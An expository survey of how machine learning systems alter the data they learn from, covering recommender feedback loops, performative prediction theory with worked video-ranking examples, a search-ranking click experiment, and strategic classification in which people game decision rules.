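# Safety and benefit of machine learning systems that interact with humans and with other learning systems

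## How a learned system comes to affect its own data

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour by being fitted to data, such as examples or feedback, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many such systems deal directly with people, for example by ranking videos, scoring loan applicants, suggesting routes to drivers, setting prices or answering questions. Their outputs affect what people do, which in turn supplies the data for the next version of the system. Judging whether such a system is safe or beneficial therefore requires studying how it changes the people and other software around it, as well as the system itself.

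Recommenders, the systems that choose what to suggest to each user of a website or app, are the usual example. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in which users' choices form the training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training. A video service, for example, might rank clips by how long it predicts each viewer will watch them. Real services work in much this way. *SWaT* (2024), a paper on short-video platforms, describes watch time as a core metric that companies optimise and predicting it as a central task in ranking.

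### Fitting a system to data

The service begins with a log in which each row records a viewer, a clip, facts about both, and the number of seconds the viewer watched. Engineers choose a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss, which scores how wrong a prediction is. If the model predicts 40 seconds and the viewer leaves after 25, the error is 15 seconds, and a squared loss gives a penalty of 225. Training adjusts the parameters over millions of rows until the average penalty stops falling. The service then uses the model to predict watch times for clips the viewer has not yet watched and puts those with the longest predicted times at the top.

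A system's objective is the quantity that training pushes it to increase or reduce. The video service in effect has two objectives, because fitting reduces prediction error and ranking by the predictions raises watch time. Neither is quite what viewers want. Watch time is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the service's value to viewers, which is harder to measure.

YouTube's history shows two ways a proxy can fail. *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) explains that YouTube's search and suggestion features had favoured videos that attracted clicks over videos that people went on to watch. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and keeps landing on people in their bedrooms talking about the match. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking, views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time counts an hour that the viewer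 later regrets the same as an hour well spent. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people do not answer a survey after every video, so where answers are missing, YouTube measures value with another model trained to predict them.

### The assumption of fixed data

The standard mathematics of training is short. In the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, the risk of a model is its average loss:

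Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D

Here θ stands for the parameters, z for one row of data, ℓ for the loss and D for the distribution from which the rows are drawn. Training looks for the θ with the smallest risk. D does not depend on θ, so the formula cannot represent a model whose use changes the data.

For some problems, it is harmless to assume that a system's predictions do not affect its data. Forecasting rain does not cause rain, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. Recommenders nonetheless make the same assumption. One common design represents every viewer and every clip as a list of numbers, and Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, object that it implicitly treats both viewers'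 preferences and the stock of content as fixed.

The assumption is useful because it lets engineers compare a thousand candidate models on one old log without showing any of them to a viewer. The comparison is misleading when deploying a candidate would have produced a different log.

### How ranking changes viewers

If two clips would hold viewers equally well and the service puts one at the top of the page, that clip will have far more viewing time by evening. Unless the engineers correct for placement, the next version of the system will rank it higher still. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a similar case to show how a recommendation can be self-fulfilling. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. They call the causal effect of a prediction on its own target "performativity", and there is now a formal theory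 of it.

This can happen even if tastes stay fixed, but when tastes or habits change, correcting for placement is not enough. Dean and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy model of boredom. A viewer has an attention span x, and the service shows a clip of quality q. Watch time is qx. The attention span then becomes 0.5x + q, so it decays by half at each step and good clips replenish it.

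Suppose the service shows clips of quality 1 for long enough that attention and watch time both settle at 2, then switches to clips of quality 0.5. A model that treats the attention span of 2 as a fixed trait of the viewer predicts a watch time of 1, which is correct for the first of the new clips. After that, attention falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and on towards 1, while watch time falls to 0.75, then 0.625, and on towards 0.5. In the long run the prediction is twice the actual watch time, and no one could have found this error from the old log. The equations are an illustration and are not based on measurements of real viewers.

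Experiments have measured how ranking changes behaviour, and the size of the effect depends heavily on what they compared. In the Netflix experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), better recommendations raised viewing hours by 0.37% and distinct titles played by 1.2%. These changes are small, but the experiment compared two versions of a mature system. The same paper cites an estimate that returning to the main recommendation method of ten years ago would cut the number of days on which subscribers watch anything by 4%. *WatchLens* (2026), an experiment on a purpose-built video platform, varied the suggestions on the page of the video being watched. Suggestions similar to the current video produced longer sessions than diverse ones, and the largest relative change was in total watch time. Viewers with diverse suggestions returned to the home feed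 more often but left the platform at about the same rate.

Both experiments measured behaviour. Viewers may watch longer because a suitable clip is easy to find or because their tastes have changed, and watch time alone does not show which.

### Retraining and reinforcement learning

Engineers retrain a service's model by fitting it again on data gathered after the last version went into use. They do this because of distribution shift, a change in the make-up of the data compared with the data used in training. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts with outside causes from shifts that the deployed model itself causes. On a video service, for example, a school holiday changes viewing whatever the ranking does, while a clip's surge after a week at the top of the page would not have happened without the ranking. Both kinds of shift appear in the log as rows of the same form, and ordinary retraining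 handles them in the same way.

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) divides the resulting loop into collecting data from users, learning from the data, and serving the results back to users, and warns that the loop can reinforce itself. A field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) suggests how strong the reinforcement can be. The platform's average user received about 400 videos a day, and the experimental campaign changed the ranking of at most one of them. Yet during the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and some of the effect on engagement lasted for several weeks. The paper attributes this to the recommender adapting to the intervention, so that a small change in ranking altered much more of what users received. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of results, but it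 is plausible given how little the campaign changed directly.

Outsiders can seldom check such explanations. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, the available data typically record what users chose but not what they had been recommended beforehand, and researchers do not know how often platforms retrain their systems. To trace how users and the recommender affect each other, researchers would need a record of the recommendations, the users' reactions and the retraining in each round of the feedback loop.

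With reinforcement learning, the system's influence becomes part of training. The system learns by trial and error. It takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts it towards actions that lead to more reward over a whole sequence. For the video service, an action would be the choice of the next clip, and the reward might be the minutes watched over an evening. The system could then favour a clip that keeps the viewer watching later clips, even if few people finish it. YouTube's 2012 post described a similar aim, to favour videos that add to viewing time over successive views as well as the next one, but this does not show that the company used reinforcement learning then. Dean and colleagues warn that these methods optimise reward aggressively and can shift viewers' preferences without anyone intending it. Developers often train such systems on simulated users, and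 most of the simulators leave out video makers' reactions.

Watch time can therefore rise for two reasons. The service may have found out more accurately what its viewers already liked, which is ordinary learning. Or it may have changed the viewers or the data in a way that makes a good score easier to reach, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. People disagree about where steering becomes manipulation.

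### How viewers and video makers change the data

People also influence the system, sometimes deliberately. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and had 750 people use it. Before a second listening session, each participant read one of several descriptions of how the algorithm inferred people's preferences. Those who read that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so differences in the songs cannot explain the gap.

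In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they do something similar on the platforms they use in daily life. Some ignore songs they enjoy because they fear getting too many similar ones. A skipped clip on the video service can therefore mean "I dislike this" or "I like this, but do not send me twenty more", and the service cannot tell which from the log. The experiment shows that the same tastes can produce different data when people's beliefs about the system differ. It does not show how large the distortion is on a commercial platform, where users get no description of the algorithm and have to guess how it works.

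Video makers have more at stake than viewers, and they change their videos to suit what they think the ranking rewards. In its 2012 post, YouTube reported that some makers had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both, saying that it rewarded a video's contribution to the whole viewing session. A system that trains on these videos is learning from data shaped partly by its own earlier objective, as makers understood it.

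### Other learning systems

Software now largely runs some video accounts. In *Agentic AI Accounts*, a study for the research organisation AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI-generated material. The accounts uploaded more than 43,000 items in a month, and one uploaded 70 in a single day. Together they had drawn over 4.5 billion views. They post in bulk, see which items TikTok's ranking promotes, and make more of those, in effect searching from the outside for what the ranking favours. The researchers found the accounts through TikTok's own recommendation feed, so the sample leans towards accounts that the ranking already favoured and cannot show how well this method works on average.

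People still run these accounts, which the study describes as semi-automated. A language-model agent could take over more of the work. A language model is software trained to produce text, and it becomes an agent when it uses software tools to act over many steps. The agent could write a script, run a video generator, upload the result, check the view counts and revise, with no person involved between rounds. The service's ranking system and the agent would then each adapt to data that the other helped produce.

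When platforms respond to AI-generated content, they change the data again. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and was testing viewer surveys to flag low-quality AI video. Human creators who never show their faces complained that the crackdown penalised them too.

A rival service can change the data that a system learns from without interacting with that system directly. Suppose a competitor's ranking starts to promote long documentaries in the evening. Viewers who like documentaries move to the competitor, and documentary makers follow them. The remaining viewers mostly prefer short clips, so the next version of the first service's system ranks short clips higher, which gives the remaining documentary fans a reason to leave. To the first service's operators, this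 looks like a change in public taste. If the competitor's system was reacting to the first service's ranking, then that ranking is part of the cause.

### What "safe" and "beneficial" mean

"Safety" and "benefit" need working definitions, because people use both words loosely and because a system whose behaviour affects its own data can look good on almost any measure that it influences.

An interaction with a learned system is safe if the likelihood and size of harm stay within a stated bound. The bound has to be set first, because otherwise the only evidence of safety is a lack of complaints. In its 2021 account, YouTube set a target of this general form, that recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, should produce less than 0.5% of all views. This target limits exposure, and turning it into a limit on harm would also require an estimate of how such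 videos affect the people who watch them.

An interaction is beneficial if it leaves specified people better off than a specified alternative would, on a measure other than the system's own objective. The answer can depend on which people are considered and on the alternative, which might be last year's ranking, a plain list of the newest clips, or no service at all. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a "diversity paradox" in which recommenders widen the range of things each person chooses while the range across the whole population shrinks. This may please a listener who finds more variety but hurt an obscure musician whose work fewer people choose.

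Measuring benefit separately from the objective guards against steering, because a system that had raised watch time by changing its viewers would pass any test that used watch time. Viewers' star ratings are a reasonable measure of benefit for a service that ranks by watch time, but they become part of the objective once the service ranks by predicted star ratings. The 15% rise in night-time use in the field experiment counts as a gain if the objective is watch time. Whether it benefited the people awake at that hour depends on their sleep and on what they thought of it the next day.

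A system can be safe without being beneficial. Suppose the video service sets its bound at one case of serious harm a year for every 10,000 viewers. It stays well below that bound by showing only nature films and stopping after an hour, but its viewers rate their evenings no higher than people who get a plain list of the newest clips. Suppose a second service has the same bound and a much better ranking. Its viewers rate their evenings much higher on average, but the ranking also sends dieting clips to people with eating disorders, and three in every 10,000 viewers come to serious harm. This service benefits its viewers as a group but is unsafe by its own standard, and a higher average rating would not make it safe.

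## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Economists worried about forecasts that alter their own outcomes long before recommender systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise his reasoning, a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about society but not predictions about natural events.

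### Public forecasts that still come true

A partial answer came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They asked when a public prediction would still come true. Let ŷ be the prediction and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let the response function R give the outcome that each prediction causes:

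y = R(ŷ)

A public prediction ŷ comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). The three economists showed that at least one such prediction exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

The proof can be drawn in a square, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If R is continuous, the curve must meet the diagonal, so at least one prediction is correct.

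Suppose a candidate's vote share is 42% plus a quarter of the published forecast, because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 50% then produces a share of 54.5%, but a forecast of 56% is correct. Now suppose instead that some of the candidate's supporters stay at home if the forecast is 50% or more, so the candidate gets 45% of the vote, and that they otherwise turn out and the candidate gets 55%. No forecast can then be right, because the result drops from 55% to 45% when the forecast reaches 50%.

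The theorem does not provide a method for finding a correct prediction, and there may be more than one. If two election forecasts name different winners and each would come true if published, the forecaster decides who wins by choosing which one to publish.

### From forecasts to trained models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the same name builds on their work. The 2020 paper opens with the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make default more likely.

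The standard formula for risk has a fixed data distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying the model with parameters θ. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The map does not specify why the data change. Applicants might change their behaviour to get a better score, or the bank's interest rates might affect their finances. But the basic version assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. The bored viewer in Dean and colleagues' toy model fits this assumption only after the viewer's attention span has settled.

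This setting differs from the one the economists studied. A learned system makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change the facts the system uses as well as the outcome. The model may also be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacted to it. For these reasons, a model whose predictions hold up after deployment may not be the one with the lowest loss.

### Stable and optimal models

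A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss after its own deployment. In symbols, a stable θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) with the data held fixed, while an optimal θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model.

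A coin-flip example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, adapted here to a video service, shows the difference. The service shows sports clips and interviews in equal numbers. Its model has one parameter, θ, and predicts that viewers will finish a sports clip with probability 0.5 + θ and an interview with probability 0.5 − θ. Clips with higher predictions get better places on the page, which makes viewers more likely to finish them. The true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ for sports clips and 0.3 − 0.2θ for interviews. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the viewer finishes the clip and 0 otherwise.

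The stable model has θ = 0.25, because 0.5 + 0.25 equals 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25. The optimal model has θ = 1/3.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted completion, sports clips | 75% | 83% |
| Actual completion after deployment, sports clips | 75% | 77% |
| Loss on data gathered under the stable model | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| Loss on data from its own deployment | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overestimates how many viewers will finish sports clips, but it has the lower loss after deployment. This is because it pushes completion rates further from 50%, and outcomes that almost always or almost never happen are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the loss. The main change for viewers is that they finish slightly more of the sports clips they are shown and slightly fewer of the interviews.

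Performative risk splits into two parts that correspond to learning and steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a candidate to replace it, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the candidate's loss on current data, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracketed term measures steering, the change in loss that comes from moving the data. When the stable video model is in use, the first term for the optimal model is 0.1944 and the bracketed term is −0.0111.

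The service's log contains only data produced by the stable model, which by definition performs best on those data. The optimal model therefore looks worse in every test on the log, and its advantage appears only after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

To find a better model, engineers have to deploy alternatives or model people's reactions. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) count A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, among the methods that can find gains that come from steering users. A company can therefore steer its users without planning to, by keeping whichever version scores best after release. If engineers know a limit on how fast the data shift as the model changes, they can use data from past deployments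 to bound an untested model's loss and rule out some models without deploying them.

### Why retraining can settle down

Many services simply retrain and deploy again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the shape of the loss. The theorem uses three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the data react. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, where the distance between two distributions is the least average movement of data points that would turn one into the other.
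- Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A strongly convex loss looks like a bowl with no flat stretches.
- Smoothness, L, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most L.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/L. After k rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εL/γ)^k times the initial distance.

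To see why, suppose two models' parameters differ by one unit. Deploying the models produces data distributions at most ε apart, so the slopes of the resulting loss curves differ by at most εL. Retraining moves each model to the lowest point of its curve, and because the curves have curvature γ, these points are at most εL/γ apart. If εL/γ is below 1, the gap between the models shrinks every round. If it is one half, ten rounds reduce the gap to less than a thousandth of its original size.

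Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. A convex loss with a flat bottom is not enough, because a small shift in the data can move its lowest point a long way. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and reactions are limited, so a service with weak feedback loses little by settling for a stable model.

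These conditions exclude many systems used in practice. For example, the losses of large neural networks are generally not strongly convex in their parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later version of the theorem that measures sensitivity in terms of predictions and does not require convexity in the parameters, but it still assumes a limit on how strongly people react.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

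In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) deals with feedback of any strength by assuming that part of each outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In the simplest case,

mean outcome = stable signal + β × prediction

where β is the strength of the feedback. Suppose the outcome is the number of minutes that people watch a long video. The signal is 10 minutes, and a higher prediction earns the video a better place, which adds viewing time. Retraining with a squared loss sets each new prediction to the mean outcome under the last one. Starting from a prediction of 0, the predictions run as follows:

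| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
| β = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | grows without limit |
| β = 1.2, penalty 0.5 | 6.7 | 12 | 16.3 | 19.7 | 33.3 |

When β is 0.5, each round adds half as much as the round before, and the total approaches 20. When β is 1.2, each round adds more than the last. No viewer could sustain this growth, so a straight-line rule with so large a β can hold only over a limited range.

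In the last row, the loss includes a penalty, δ, for large predictions. Developers usually add such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty weakens the feedback. Each new prediction becomes (signal + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ), and retraining converges if the size of β is less than 1 + δ. However, the model it converges to is still wrong, because when it predicts 33.3 minutes, people watch for 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50 minutes.

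Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of items by their stable signals, but not the absolute numbers. Suppose a second video has a signal of only 8 minutes, but the first model predicts 100 minutes for it and 0 for the better video. With β at 0.5, five rounds of retraining bring the predictions to 18.6 for the weaker video and 19.4 for the better one, which ranks them correctly. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 16 and 20.

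If the service needs only a ranking, it can rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions then converge to the pattern of the stable signal from almost any start, however strong the positive feedback. Convergence can be slow. If the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, one measure of the remaining error is guaranteed to shrink by only a tenth per round, so removing 90% of it could take up to 22 rounds.

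These ranking results depend on β being the same for every item, but on a real page some items probably gain more from a good position than others. Hardt's formulas also cover a β that varies between items, and in that case the ranking can be wrong. If the video with a signal of 10 has a β of 0.2, its prediction settles at 12.5. If the video with a signal of 8 has a β of 0.5, its prediction settles at 16, so it ranks first despite its weaker signal.

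Engineers can also estimate β from the retraining history. In the first row of the table, the prediction rose by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, so the estimate of β is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The signal is then 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes. This method works only if the signal and β stay constant between rounds. If a school holiday began between two retrainings, the engineers would mistake part of its effect for feedback.

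### Convergence and benefit

Convergence means that another round of retraining would not change the model. In Hardt's model without a penalty, it also means that predictions match average outcomes. People may still be worse off than without the system.

Suppose that 5% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's ordinary interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises their rate enough to add half a point of actual risk. As the bank retrains its model, the prediction settles at 10%, and 10% of the group default. An auditor would find that the predictions match the defaults exactly, although half the defaults would not have happened at the ordinary rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a default impoverishes the borrower as well as costing the lender money, and that supervised learning normally doesn't account for the harm to the borrower. They also cite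 research showing that common fairness rules for lending may fail to help a disadvantaged group in the long run.

A stable signal is not necessarily good, either. Hardt suggests it might represent a video's quality, but a problem gambler's attraction to betting videos could also be independent of the model, and retraining would pick it up just as well.

In some cases, a prediction leads people to prevent the outcome it predicted. Wisconsin uses an early warning system that predicts which pupils will drop out of high school. If schools help the pupils with high predicted risks and the help works, fewer of them drop out than the system predicted, and an evaluation based only on accuracy would count this benefit against the system.

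### Measuring the power to steer

Morgenstern had noticed that a forecaster with a monopoly affects events more than one of several competing forecasters. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner turned this observation into a measure that they call performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average over participants u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

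Here z(u) is a participant's data under the firm's current conduct, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist measures the difference. An investigator has to choose the participants, the possible actions and the outcome, and the number is meaningful only for those choices. For a video platform, the participants might be viewers and the outcome might be hours spent on one genre. The investigator does not need to know the firm's prices, competitors or aims, which are hard to establish in the markets where large platforms operate.

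Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm's possible gain from steering is at most proportional to its performative power. A firm with no such power can only learn from the data it has, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In their simple market model, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, while competition reduces it.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures a search engine's ability to redirect clicks. The question had come up in an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. That service appeared in eye-catching boxes, while rival services dropped lower in the results.

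The researchers could not alter Google's algorithm, so they built a Chrome extension that imitated changes to it. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension during their everyday searches. For each Google search, it hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, then displayed either the normal page or one of six altered versions, chosen at random. The altered versions swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. Participants knew about the study, but feedback from a test round gave no sign that people noticed the changes. The researchers recorded 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625 after cleaning the data, nearly all from Google.

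The first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24%, a 44% drop. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The largest effect was on searches that normally brought up a shopping box, 3.2% of the total. On those, moving the first result down one place and showing ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with leaving it in first place with no ads or boxes.

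Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. If a search engine retrained on those clicks alone, they would therefore appear to confirm almost any of these orders, which is the echo-chamber problem in a real system. Relevance also affected clicks, since Google's original first result received more clicks in the top position than its replacements did.

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical. But the Commission's decision reports a loss of similar size in the UK for a demotion of two places. The researchers also changed one search at a time and assumed that each change did not affect behaviour in the next search. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would respond to months of altered rankings, when they might learn to scroll further or switch search engines.

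Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also sketched how an investigator could turn such figures into an estimate of Google's power over a rival comparison site. Suppose that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. Suppose also that the effect is a fifth smaller for a site in second place than for one in first, and apply this smaller effect to all of them. Then Google can influence

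0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30%

of the site's search traffic. The first figure has some support, since the Commission found that Google supplied up to 82% of the incoming traffic of comparison services in 2012. The 70% and the one-fifth reduction are assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the result a conservative lower bound, but the 66% is the largest effect in the experiment and comes from a small subset of searches. With the 44% loss from a one-place demotion alone, the same calculation gives about 20%. Either figure would matter to a business that depends on search traffic.

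### Changing people and learning about them

Services often try a system on some people before extending it to everyone. A routing company might test a model in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area, or a job centre might try one in Bavaria before the rest of Germany adopts it. The pilot group reacts to the predictions, which makes it a less reliable guide to everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how misleading the pilot group can be.

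Their results bound the gap between a model's error on the pilot group and its error on the wider population. The bound generally grows, and so guarantees less, as predictions change the data of a larger share of the pilot group. In the worst case, the pilot group behaves as predicted and the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might follow every forecast while drivers elsewhere avoid whatever the app recommends. The model would then look excellent until the company released it.

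Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the bound with German labour-market records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. They considered a model that predicts long-term unemployment so that job centres can offer training to those at high risk. Within 14 days, at least one recorded characteristic had changed for 1,816 people, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than about 0.3 on the logistic loss scale, where guessing 50% for everyone scores 0.69. Changes in people's data accounted for 0.29 of that bound, and the limited sample size for only 0.01.

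The 0.3 is an upper bound under worst-case assumptions, and the real gap could be far smaller. Records of past predictions are seldom available, so the illustration assumes that predictions caused the changes in people's records. It shows how quickly the guarantee weakens, but doesn't estimate how much accuracy an actual job centre would lose.

If a service cannot avoid changing its pilot group, the paper recommends expanding with the model fitted before anyone reacted, because that model has the strongest guarantee on new people. Data from later rounds are still useful for estimating what share of people will react.

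## How people adapt to systems that judge or rank them

In the theory of performative prediction, deploying a model can change the data, but the theory doesn't specify why. One common reason is that people change what the system can observe about them to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils with a learned model. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school well, so the model might use it. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

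### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game. The decision-maker moves first and publishes a rule, f, that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features, x. Each person then picks the new features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. The decision-maker can predict this response, so it looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has reacted. Accuracy refers to people's original features, because the model assumes that the changes do not make anyone better qualified.

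Suppose a college wants to admit applicants who would score at least 60 on a test without coaching. Admission is worth 1 to each applicant. Coaching in exam technique costs 0.1 per extra point and teaches nothing about the subject. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who would score 55 can pay 0.5 for coaching and gain admission. Anyone who would score at least 50 can pass without paying more than admission is worth. If the college raises the pass mark to 70, only the applicants it wants, those who would score at least 60, can do so.

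Real rules use many features, and the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if each set of features has a price that does not depend on where a person started, as with books. Without that condition, even finding a good approximation is, in general, computationally intractable under standard assumptions. Their method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the researchers had somewhat misjudged how hard it was to game.

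### Who pays for a stricter rule

The higher pass mark makes the college's decisions accurate again, but qualified applicants between 60 and 69 now have to pay for coaching. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden:

social burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | the person is qualified]

It is an average over all qualified people, including those who can pass without paying. If there is one applicant at each whole score from 0 to 99, 40 of them are qualified, and the three pass marks below give these results:

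| | Mark of 60 | Mark of 65 | Mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified applicants admitted | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Total paid by unqualified applicants | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total paid by qualified applicants | 0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Social burden | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.1375 |

Applicants spend 5.5 on coaching whichever mark the college chooses. Raising the mark shifts this spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones, and a qualified applicant at 60 ends up spending as much as admission is worth.

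Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. Any rule that is more accurate after people react than the rule that ignores their reactions also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that people need more effort or money the further they raise their apparent chance of being qualified, and that lowering it takes none. Earlier research had mostly looked for the most accurate rule, which has the highest burden in the range worth considering. A compromise may be better. In the example, a mark of 65 removes half the college's errors and imposes about a quarter of the burden.

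The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose some applicants have to travel to the coaching centre, and each point costs them 0.2. If the college sets the mark at 60, qualified applicants in both groups pay nothing. If it sets the mark at 70, the burden is twice as high for the group that has to travel. Qualified applicants in this group who score between 60 and 64 would have to pay more than admission is worth, so they skip the coaching and the college rejects them. Milli and colleagues show that making a rule more accurate widens such gaps between groups.

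### Gaming and improvement

If the applicants had studied the subject instead of exam technique, the college would have been glad of their higher scores. Raising the mark to cancel out every reaction treats both kinds of effort alike. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate them by asking what a person's reaction does to the quality that the decision-maker cares about:

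improvement = average quality after people react − average quality before

A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive. Otherwise it encourages what they call gaming, which changes the rule's decision without changing the underlying quality.

Their main example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and help write. Contributors may be better engineers because contributing builds skill, or because skilled engineers are more likely to contribute. Both explanations can produce identical records, but rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only if contributing builds skill.

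A method that could always find a rule that encourages improvement would therefore also reveal which explanation was true. Miller and colleagues used this observation to prove that designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. They proved a similar result for specifying the kind of costs that Milli and colleagues assume. Intuition is a poor substitute for this causal knowledge. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, although it sounds plausible that it would.

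The effect of a rule depends on what people find easiest to change as well as on how its features are causally related to quality, so checking that every feature is a cause of quality is not enough. For example, a test score does not cause knowledge, but rewarding the score still makes people more knowledgeable if cheating is difficult and studying is the easiest way to raise it.

People's reactions may help decision-makers learn which features cause success and which only predict it. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. Suppose that 16 of the 20 applicants who arrive in expensive cars would succeed (80%), compared with 48 of the other 80 (60%). The university starts to favour applicants with expensive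 cars, so 40 of the other 80 rent one. If the renters are typical of their group, 24 of them would succeed. The success rate among applicants with expensive cars then falls to 40 out of 60, or 67%, while the rate among the rest stays at 60%. A model retrained on the new records would give cars less weight. If the university had rewarded grades and pupils had studied harder, more of them would have succeeded, and grades would have kept their weight.

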